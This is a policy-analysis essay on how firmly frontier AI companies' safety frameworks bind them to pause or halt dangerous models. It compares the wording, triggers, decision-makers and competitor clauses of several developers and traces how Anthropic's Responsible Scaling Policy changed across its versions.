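# Permissive and obligatory language in frontier AI safety commitments

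## What separates a duty from a permission in a safety commitment?

Frontier AI safety commitments are published statements in which the companies that build the most capable AI models say how they will handle severe risks from those models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. They appear in three kinds of text. A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it tests its models and what it does when it finds dangerous abilities. A charter, such as the one OpenAI published in 2018, sets out a company's mission and principles. A public pledge is a shorter text that several companies endorse together, often at a government's invitation, as they did at the White House in July 2023 and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed at Seoul to publish frameworks and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*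 (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities. By March 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

Much of a framework consists of if-then commitments, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them. If a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability, the company takes a stated step, such as tighter security or a delay. METR proposed this pattern in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which called for developers to say in advance which abilities they could not yet handle safely and to be ready to pause if a model reached them before the safeguards were ready. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. The frameworks that followed are often vague about what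 the company will do once a threshold is reached. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision.

### From "may" to "shall"

People who write technical standards have had to define such words, since two manufacturers who read "should" differently may build equipment that does not work together. The usual reference is RFC 2119, a short memo written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The memo, *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), ranks the words by how strict a requirement they state. "May" marks an item as truly optional, so vendors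 conform whether or not they include it. "Should" lets a vendor depart from the item for valid reasons, but only after understanding and weighing the full implications. "Must", "shall" and "required" all state an absolute requirement.

Bradner's definition of "should" is stricter than the everyday one. Suppose a company's policy says that it should hold back a model with certain abilities, and the company releases one without ever discussing whether to make an exception. Under Bradner's definition, the company has broken the policy, even if there were good reasons to release the model.

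The memo omits two expressions that matter a great deal in safety commitments. One is "aim to", which describes an effort. A company that aims to finish its tests before release but doesn't may well have kept its word, and to show otherwise, an outsider has to prove that the company wasn't really trying. "Aim to" is therefore stronger than "may" but weaker than "should".

"Will" is harder to classify because it can state a promise or a forecast. IEEE's *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, part of an engineering association's style manual, reserves "will" for statements of fact. It also bars "must" from requirements, which leaves only "shall". *Specification Do's & Don'ts*, from Southeastern Louisiana University's purchasing office, instead treats "must", "shall" and "will" as interchangeable words of command. When a company tells the public "we will pause", most readers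 hear a promise, and that seems the fairer reading of a document meant to reassure them. A qualifier can undo that promise, though. "We will consider pausing" is obligatory language, but it obliges the company only to consider a pause.

Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, updated RFC 2119 so that its definitions of words such as "must" apply only when the words are in capitals. In lower case, they keep their normal English meanings. The same is therefore true of a safety framework written in ordinary prose with no definitions clause. Bradner also noted that the force of the words depends on the requirement level of the document they appear in, so a "must" in an optional standard binds only those who claim to follow the standard.

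### Who holds the other end of a duty

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) complained that lawyers used the single word "right" for several different relations, and he distinguished them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four basic elements of his scheme as the claim, the privilege, the power and the immunity. It describes the scheme as widely accepted, though scholars dispute some details.

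A claim and its matching duty are one relation described from two sides. If a landowner has a claim that a neighbour stay off the land, the neighbour owes the landowner a duty to stay off. A privilege is the absence of a duty. The landowner may walk on the land because nobody has a claim that the landowner keep away. Privileges and duties hold toward particular people. If the landowner contracts with one neighbour not to enter a certain field, the landowner owes that neighbour a duty to stay out but owes no such duty to anyone else.

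Read this way, a clause saying that a company "may pause" usually records a privilege the company already had. Unless the company had promised customers or investors a release, no one had grounds to object to a delay. The clause might still be useful as a warning to investors, but it doesn't oblige the company to pause.

"Must pause" is a more awkward case because the verb suggests a duty, but the document may not name anyone to whom the company owes it. If no one holds a matching claim, the company legally keeps its privilege to release the model, regardless of the policy's wording. The sentence can still matter morally and direct the company's staff without a court enforcing it.

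In Hohfeld's terms, a power is the ability to change a legal relation, as when a person accepts an offer and so creates a contract. Someone with an ordinary contractual claim is largely immune to such changes, because the other party usually can't cancel the claim alone. Readers of a company policy have no such protection. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance arrangements, AI laboratories revise their voluntary commitments unilaterally, and no forum requires them to justify their safety decisions.

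### Promises that depend on the promisor's wish

In contract law, an illusory promise uses the words of commitment but leaves performance to the speaker's own wish. H2O's *Illusory Promises*, a page from an open collection of legal teaching materials, uses the sale of a car as an example. "Give me $500 and I'll sell you my car" is a valid offer. It fails if the seller adds "if I feel like it", because the seller has shown no intention to be bound. The offer is still valid if the seller instead adds "if it rains tomorrow", since the seller doesn't control the weather.

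H2O's remaining example, "I'll sell you my car if I mow the lawn tomorrow," is probably an illusory promise, because the seller decides whether to mow the lawn. It still has the form of a real condition, since the mowing either happens or doesn't. A pause clause in a safety commitment that applies "if we determine that the risk is unacceptable" is somewhat similar, because the determination looks like an event in the world but the company controls it.

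The same page also covers contracts for an indefinite quantity. A buyer who agrees to purchase goods without guaranteeing a minimum quantity has made no commitment a court can enforce. A promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" has the same problem if it doesn't define the minimum that counts as appropriate.

The comparison with contract law has limits. A published safety framework is not ordinarily a contract, since members of the public give nothing in exchange for it, so the doctrine works here as a test of content. Contract law also allows some reserved choices. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, cites an agreement that was a contract even though one side could cancel, because that side had to exercise its judgement as a fiduciary for others (someone bound to act in other people's interests) and could not cancel arbitrarily. So a commitment can have content even if the company judges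 for itself when it is triggered. Much depends on whether the text specifies who makes the determination, on what evidence and by what standard. If it does, a dishonest determination at least breaches the text, but with only "we determine", it is very hard to show that the company determined wrongly.

### Six questions for any clause

Frantz and Siddiki (2020), in *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, describe a method political scientists use to analyze rules. They divide a rule into the actor, the action, whatever receives the action, the conditions, the word that gives the rule its force, and an "or else" that attaches a sanction. They place words of force, such as "may" and "shall", on a continuum. Both the word of force and the "or else" are optional, so a sentence can be a complete rule in their grammar without a sanction.

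Adapted to safety commitments, the method yields six questions:

1. Who must act? "We" might mean the chief executive, the board or a safety committee.
2. What act does the clause require, and how strong is the verb attached to it? Pausing is one act and considering a pause is another.
3. What triggers it? Exceptions belong here as well, since "unless a rival has released a similar model" narrows the trigger.
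4. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred?
5. Who can change the text?
6. Who can enforce it, and by what means?

The answers to the last three are seldom in the sentence that contains the promise. They tend to be in a governance section, an amendment clause or the general law, which is one reason a reader who looks only at the verbs can misjudge a document. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares several frameworks by where they place judgement. In OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group assesses residual risk (the risk left after safeguards), but the company's leadership makes the final decision and may accept that risk.

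A procedural commitment is a promise to test, report, publish or consult, while a substantive commitment is a promise about the outcome, for example that no model above a stated level of risk will go on sale. OpenAI's earlier framework, which METR quotes, had both. It allowed deployment only of models that scored "medium" or lower after safeguards, and it separately set out "procedural commitments" on governance. A company that runs the promised test and files the report has met its procedural commitment, even if it then releases a dangerous model. Some clauses sound substantive but are procedural. For example, a company can satisfy "We will not release the model until the board has reviewed it" by having the board review and approve the model.

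Outsiders can check procedural promises more easily than promises about outcomes. They can see whether a report appeared by its deadline, but people can argue indefinitely over whether a risk was acceptable. However, an audit limited to procedure doesn't assess whether the safeguards work. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic committed to roughly annual outside reviews and limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

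A procedural duty can also make it visible when a developer departs from a substantive rule. METR's 2023 proposal let a developer keep scaling up its models in some scenarios where rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had exhausted other ways of preventing it. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

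### One pause clause, four ways

Take an invented company whose policy deals with models that might help untrained people make biological weapons. Its pause clause could read in any of these ways, the last of them as an act of a legislature:

- **"May":** "We may pause the release of a model if we consider its risks unacceptable."
- **Self-judged "must":** "We must pause the release of a model if we determine that its risks are unacceptable."
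- **"Should" with an outside judge:** "We should pause the release of a model if our outside evaluator publicly reports that it has crossed the biological-weapons threshold. If we release it anyway, we will publish our reasons that day."
- **Statutory "shall not":** "A developer shall not deploy a model that an accredited evaluator has reported to be over the biological-weapons threshold. The attorney general may seek a civil penalty for each day of violation."

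| | "May" | Self-judged "must" | "Should" with an outside judge | Statutory "shall not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Nobody | The company | The company | Every developer the act covers |
| What act? | None | Pause release | Pause release, or publish reasons for going ahead | Keep the model off the market |
| What triggers it? | Risks the company finds unacceptable | Risks the company finds unacceptable | A public report that the model crossed the threshold | A report that the model is over the threshold |
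| Who judges the trigger? | The company | The company | The evaluator | An accredited evaluator |
| Who can change the text? | The company | The company | The company | The legislature |
| Who can enforce it? | Nobody | Nobody outside the company | Nobody in court, though any reader can spot a breach | The attorney general, in court |

Now suppose tests show that the model gives novices substantial help, in the same week that a competitor releases something similar. Under the self-judged "must", the managers can reason that the competitor's model already offers this help, that theirs adds little, and that the risk is therefore acceptable. The condition is then unmet, so the duty never arises. The company can release the model without breaching the clause, even though it says "must", and an outsider would struggle to identify a breach.

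The "should" clause also leaves the company free to release the model. But the evaluator's report is already public, so the managers can't avoid the clause by redefining its trigger. If they go ahead, they have to publish their reasons the same day, and if they publish nothing, they clearly breach the clause. In this case the "should" clause constrains the company more despite its weaker verb, although the company can rewrite either clause and nobody can sue over either.

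This ranking can reverse. An evaluator is hardly independent if the company picks it, pays it and gives it access to only part of the system, and a company that expects a bad report could amend the clause shortly before it arrives. Inside a company that makes its determinations honestly, the "must" probably does more, because a safety officer who can tell the chief executive that the policy leaves no choice is in a stronger position than one who can only cite a recommendation. But commercial pressure on the determination will tend to be greatest when a valuable model is ready for sale, which is when the clause matters.

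The statute changes the answers to the last two questions, because the developer can no longer rewrite the text and a public official can take the developer to court. But the ban applies only after an evaluator has reported, so a developer can avoid it by not submitting its model for evaluation. To close this gap, the legislature would have to add a procedural duty to submit every model for testing.

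Under the enforcement sentence, the attorney general also "may" seek a penalty but doesn't have to. Frantz and Siddiki give an example from organic farming in which a series of duties likewise ends in an official's discretion. Farmers must follow the regulations. If they don't, certifiers must suspend or revoke their certification, and if the certifiers don't, the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifiers' accreditation. If the attorney general declines to act, a person harmed by the model can't enforce the ban unless the law gives that person standing, the legal right to bring the claim. Similarly, under Delaware's corporation law, the directors of public benefit corporations "shall" balance profit against other interests, but few people have standing to sue to enforce that duty.

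## What do current frameworks require when a model is judged too dangerous?

Of six large developers other than Anthropic, three have promised in firm language to stop building a model whose risks they can't control. Microsoft "will pause" development and deployment, Meta will "stop development", and OpenAI instructs itself to "halt further development". Google DeepMind and Amazon use firm language about release instead. Only xAI uses "may" for the act of stopping. Anthropic's promise to pause has become conditional. METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of these policies, but notes that each policy takes its own approach.

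The wording in the table comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the frameworks Microsoft, Meta and Amazon published in February 2025, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as revised in September 2025. Later revisions may have changed any of these clauses.

| Company and date of text | Verb | Trigger | Who decides | Exceptions |
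|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Halt" development; "must have" safeguards before release | Halt: Critical capability, with no safeguards yet specified for it. Release: High capability | The chief executive or a delegate, on an internal group's advice; the board may reverse | Requirements can drop if a rival releases or develops a similar model with weaker safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Release "only after" approval | The model reaches a critical capability level | An internal governance body | Adoption of the protocols may depend on other developers (wording of February 2025) |
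| Meta, February 2025 | "Stop" development; "do not release" | Stop: the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't mitigate the risk. No release: significant uplift towards one | Company leadership | None stated, though a rival's model can undo the trigger |
| xAI, August 2025 | "May" shut the system down | Running it would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | The company | None needed |
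| Microsoft, February 2025 | "Will pause" development and deployment | A risk the company can't sufficiently mitigate | Executive officers or their delegates | None stated |
| Amazon, February 2025 | "Will not deploy" | The model meets a threshold and tests can't confirm that the safeguards work | Senior executives | None stated |

Microsoft's clause has the strictest wording, since it covers both development and deployment and applies until the company's mitigations are sufficient. But executives must first identify a risk that they can't sufficiently mitigate, and an inconclusive test might not meet that condition. Amazon's clause is narrower but stricter about inconclusive results, because the company has promised not to deploy if its own evaluation can't confirm that the safeguards work.

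xAI's shutdown clause is weak, but the company also set numerical conditions for release. Its model had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological weapons. On MASK, a benchmark for whether models lie under pressure, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time. Anyone with access to the tests could check these limits, which is more than one can do with "sufficiently mitigate". A model that lies on 49% of the questions would still pass.

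### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's text deserves a closer look because it is detailed and there is good evidence that the company still uses it. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) for its November models still rated them by the framework's High and Critical levels, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

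The framework covers "severe harm", by which OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing route to such harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. OpenAI tracks three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
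| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems on its own, or plans and executes new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

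At the High level, a model generally "must have" safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and appropriate security during development. At the Critical level, the company must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Requirements differ by area. A High rating for self-improvement calls for stronger security controls, but that row of the framework has no requirement for safeguards against misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). A separate provision on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards once a model is rated High in any of the three areas. This matters now because, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, and it is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released.

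A danger outside the three areas doesn't trigger the pause clause. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 and moved it to its rules on model behaviour and product use. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. In the same article, Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider societal and regulatory issue. Nuclear and radiological risks have a middle status. For these, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards and "consider further actions" with the US government, which is permissive language that includes no duty to stop.

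### What ends a halt

For each area, the entry at Critical requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read alone, the clause lets development resume once the company has decided what these measures should be, even if it has not yet put them in place.

The rest of the framework closes part of this gap. It also requires sufficient safeguards while a Critical model is being developed, so finishing the specification isn't enough to make further training compliant. OpenAI has to stop building the model until a Critical standard exists, and can then continue under safeguards that it judges sufficient. This is reasonable for a company that thinks it can develop such a model safely, but it is considerably weaker than a promise not to build one.

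The 2025 text contains no Critical standard. Its appendix gives examples of safeguards against misuse and misalignment only for High models, and its list of security practices is also for High models. OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The update was still a plan in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published when the company had preliminary evidence that a model might be Critical: "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework". When the Critical rating followed two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used the 2025 definition of the threshold.

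An outsider reading the framework could know in advance that OpenAI had promised to stop development at the Critical threshold, but not what would allow it to start again. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The clause doesn't require the company to publish the new standard before resuming work. OpenAI promises to disclose information about its safeguards for models above the High threshold, but only for major deployments, which may come long after training has resumed.

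The trigger also depends on judgement. Every covered model goes through automated tests with preset scores that indicate it may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, then reviews the results. The group weighs a high score alongside other evidence and may request deeper study by experts before it reaches a view. For models that may be nearing Critical, the framework lets the group decide when to request such a study. This flexibility is useful because automated tests can be wrong in either direction, but it means no test result stops development automatically.

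### Who can overrule the safety group

The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend changes. OpenAI instructs the group to "strive" for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can reject its recommendations. It can also decide without the group, which the framework says has no ability to "filibuster".

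Leadership's power of "accepting any residual risks" is in tension with the rule that a High model "must have" sufficient safeguards. Suppose the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive approves the release anyway. On one reading, the chief executive has broken the framework, because the power to accept residual risk covers only the risk that remains after the safeguards have met the standard. On another, the chief executive's approval makes the safeguards count as sufficient, so there is no breach. The first reading seems better to me as a matter of language, since under the second the word "must" would require very little.

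In practice, nobody below the board can hold the chief executive to such a commitment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the safety group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch.

The framework doesn't put a number on "sufficiently minimize" or state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. For that reason, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That slightly overstates the problem, because OpenAI does have to identify the ways the harm could come about, match safeguards to each, and record how effective the safeguards are and what risk remains. A careless release would leave a gap in that record, but OpenAI could complete the record and still release a model based on an optimistic judgement.

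The board, which ranks above the chief executive, has real power over management. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the full board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course where necessary. But the framework doesn't oblige the committee to review any particular release, or the board to step in when leadership overrides the safety group. Employees can find out about an override by requesting a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Amendments to the framework follow the same process as releases, in which the group recommends and leadership decides, so the person who can accept the risk can also approve a change to the rule.

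### OpenAI's competitor clause

A further provision deals with rivals. In the announcement of the 2025 version, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached four conditions:

1. OpenAI first rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
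2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework uses "could adjust" where the announcement uses "may adjust", and adds that OpenAI will share information to support its claim to be more protective. Its clause is also slightly broader, since it can apply when a rival has developed such a system but not released it.

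Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement most easily, although OpenAI set no deadline for it. They can check the comparison with the rival if OpenAI shares enough detail. The other two conditions depend on OpenAI's own assessment. The third condition, on overall risk, gets easier to satisfy as the rival's conduct gets worse, because one more dangerous model may add little risk if another is already freely available.

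A less conspicuous provision, which may matter more, requires the Safety Advisory Group to consider, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release. This includes public evidence of how well other companies protect their models. The four conditions don't apply to this assessment. The group could therefore conclude that modest safeguards are sufficient because similar models are already on the market, and OpenAI would not have formally lowered any requirement or had to announce an adjustment. Nobody can measure the effect of a release without knowing what else is available, as OpenAI could point out, but the provision still makes the public acknowledgement a weaker protection than it appears.

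### How a relative standard can fall

Meta promised to stop developing any model in its Critical category, which covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and whose risk Meta couldn't mitigate in the planned deployment. On a natural reading, a model no longer enables something uniquely once another available model enables it too, so a competitor's release could take Meta's model out of the Critical category without any change to the model. Amazon's threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons also depends on what else is available, because it measures a model's help against research and tools that are already public.

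Google DeepMind's reasoning concerns marginal risk, the risk that one company's model adds to what others have already created. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company argued that some protections have much less social value unless all relevant developers adopt them, and said that its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted them. For example, excellent security at Google DeepMind prevents less harm if a thief can copy an equally capable model from a badly secured rival. Unlike OpenAI's competitor clause, that passage set no minimum level of protection relative to a rival's.

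A hypothetical case shows how such a standard can fall. Two companies each have a rule against releasing any model that raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by more than 0.3 percentage points.

1. Company A is the only one with a dangerous model. Without safeguards the model would add 2 points, and with them it adds 0.1. The rule requires the safeguards.
2. Company B breaks the rule and releases a comparable model without safeguards, which adds 2 points.
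3. Company A reassesses. Most people who would misuse its model can already use B's, so two unprotected models would together add 2.2 points. A's share of the increase is now only 0.2, and A removes its safeguards.
4. Company B comes under new management that wants to comply. With A's model unprotected, B's also adds only 0.2 points, so the rule no longer requires B to restore anything.

Both companies now satisfy the rule, and the risk is 2.2 points higher than it would be without their models. If both had kept their safeguards, the increase would have been about 0.2 points. Each company treats the other's conduct as fixed, so neither counts the 2 points they could remove together.

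The result depends on how readily attackers would switch between models. If A's model is easier to use or more capable than B's, its real contribution is larger than 0.2, and A would keep its safeguards if it assessed this honestly. But safeguards also block some legitimate requests, such as those from people who defend computer networks, and they achieve little if attackers have an equally good alternative. A company that stops alone may simply send its customers to a less careful one. These points support some adjustment in response to rivals, but they don't show that the adjustment should be automatic or secret.

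OpenAI's fourth condition would block the complete removal of safeguards in step 3, since A would have to remain more protective than B. If every developer adopted that condition and kept to it, none could use the clause to undercut the rest. But one developer that ignores it is enough to start the decline. The others would then only have to be more protective than the least careful company, which requires little if that company has no safeguards.

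A fixed baseline avoids part of this problem. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in creating biological or chemical threats with the help available from 2021 tools, and it measures self-improvement against a 2024 baseline. A competitor's release in 2026 can't raise either baseline, so it can't stop a model from counting as High. OpenAI's capability thresholds are therefore more stable than Meta's, though rivals' behaviour can still affect which safeguards OpenAI considers sufficient.

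### Where the firm verbs fall

When a model is judged too dangerous, the central clauses of five of the six companies' frameworks use some of the firmest verbs in their documents. OpenAI's framework uses "must" and "halt" for stopping a dangerous model, and its introduction says "won't deploy". xAI's shutdown clause is looser. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for large steps, which might suggest that companies promise firmly to test and report but only loosely to stop. Of the six companies, only xAI fits that description well.

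OpenAI's procedural commitments are more mixed. It "will" document the safety group's decisions and publish the scope of its testing, its results and its reasons for major deployments, although it may redact or summarize them to protect safety or intellectual property. Its language on outside scrutiny is much looser. OpenAI will work with independent evaluators of a model's capabilities if it deems the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". A similar condition applies to outside tests of its safeguards, and the safety group "may opt" to seek independent expert opinion.

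OpenAI's duty to halt is worded as a "must", but it is weakened because the company itself judges whether the duty applies and has kept the most freedom over whether anyone else examines its finding. If OpenAI judges a model to be below Critical and decides against outside testing, the public has only the company's published summary to judge whether it should have halted.

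## How did Anthropic's promise to pause become conditional?

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Since February 2026, the policy has required a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on what Anthropic knows or believes about its competitors. In any other situation, the company decides whether to delay.

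The policy has had nine versions, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, with less specific tests and requirements |
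| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI research in two, and drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of thieves that one security standard has to stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the commitment with company plans, industry recommendations and three scenarios about competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the threshold for automated AI research, and states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
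| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Makes the threshold for automated AI research harder to meet |

No later version appears to have replaced 3.4 by early December 2026.

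### The promise in versions 1 and 2

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out levels of capability and the protections each one required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. This commitment didn't depend on what Anthropic's rivals were doing.

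The second version of the policy kept the central promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic itself judged what was acceptable, but the commitment was worded as an obligation and covered training as well as release.

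Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened several details of its policy. In version 2.0, it stopped using tests specified in advance and required a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. A model's ability to replicate itself now prompted more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic also replaced lists of specific safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve, and it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months. It gave practical reasons, for instance that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Some of these changes probably improved the testing, but they also gave Anthropic more say over whether it had kept its promises.

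Version 2 had a competitor clause too. If a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. The clause was an exception to a general rule and applied only when a specific event triggered it.

By early 2026 the rule was becoming hard to apply. In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Crossing it would have required the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, though it gave competition as the main reason.

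### Plans and recommendations in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that one company can't keep the overall risk from AI low by itself. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It also said its previous policy had committed it to safeguards whatever other developers did, which isn't quite right, given the competitor clause in version 2.

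Anthropic set out two lists for each capability threshold: its own plans, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do, and recommendations for the whole industry, which it hopes to promote but "cannot commit to following" alone.

The entry on AI that can automate research shows how far apart the two lists are. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument on three points:

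- No user, even a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model.
- The same is true of malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive.
- The model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own.

Anthropic's own plans for that threshold are mostly activities. It will complete ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for problems, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the findings. It could do all of this and still be unable to make the strong argument it recommends, and the plan doesn't require it to stop in that case. Anthropic ends the entry by warning that it can't make guarantees by itself about the safety of AI this advanced.

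Even the word "will" is weaker here than it looks because, according to a footnote, the list of company plans only summarizes commitments made elsewhere. One source is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of goals with target dates. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments", though it does pursue them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal on finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards as completed in October 2026, ahead of the target date of 1 January 2027. But Anthropic sets the goals, grades itself on them and may change them, so a missed goal doesn't oblige it to delay a model.

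### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The remaining part of the promise to pause is in an appendix on competitors. Two of the appendix's three scenarios apply only to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't trigger either scenario unless it also crosses that threshold.

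| Scenario | Evidence needed | Commitment | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it matches them |
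| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay in a close race where at least one rival has weak safeguards, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and its competitors aren't all safe. Anthropic gave this same situation as its reason for rewriting the policy, so the omission is hardly an oversight. Still, in a close race, one developer with weak safeguards is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match developers with strong ones.

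Uncertainty has the same effect, although doubt might be expected to favour caution in a policy about catastrophic risk. If Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are or how well they protect their models, it lacks the evidence that would oblige it to wait. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement.

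### When Anthropic is in the lead

The first scenario contains the strongest remaining pause clause. The six questions for any clause have these answers:

1. **Who must act?** Anthropic. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on risk assessments and on the development plans that follow from them.
2. **What act?** Anthropic "will" require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and "will" delay development and deployment "as needed" to get one. The verb is firm, but the length of the delay is open.
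3. **What triggers it?** A highly capable model, existing or imminent, together with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.
4. **Who judges the trigger?** Anthropic judges both parts.
5. **Who can change the text?** The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice.
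6. **Who can enforce it?** The policy gives no outsider that power. Employees can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they wish, and Anthropic must investigate. An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its main procedures.

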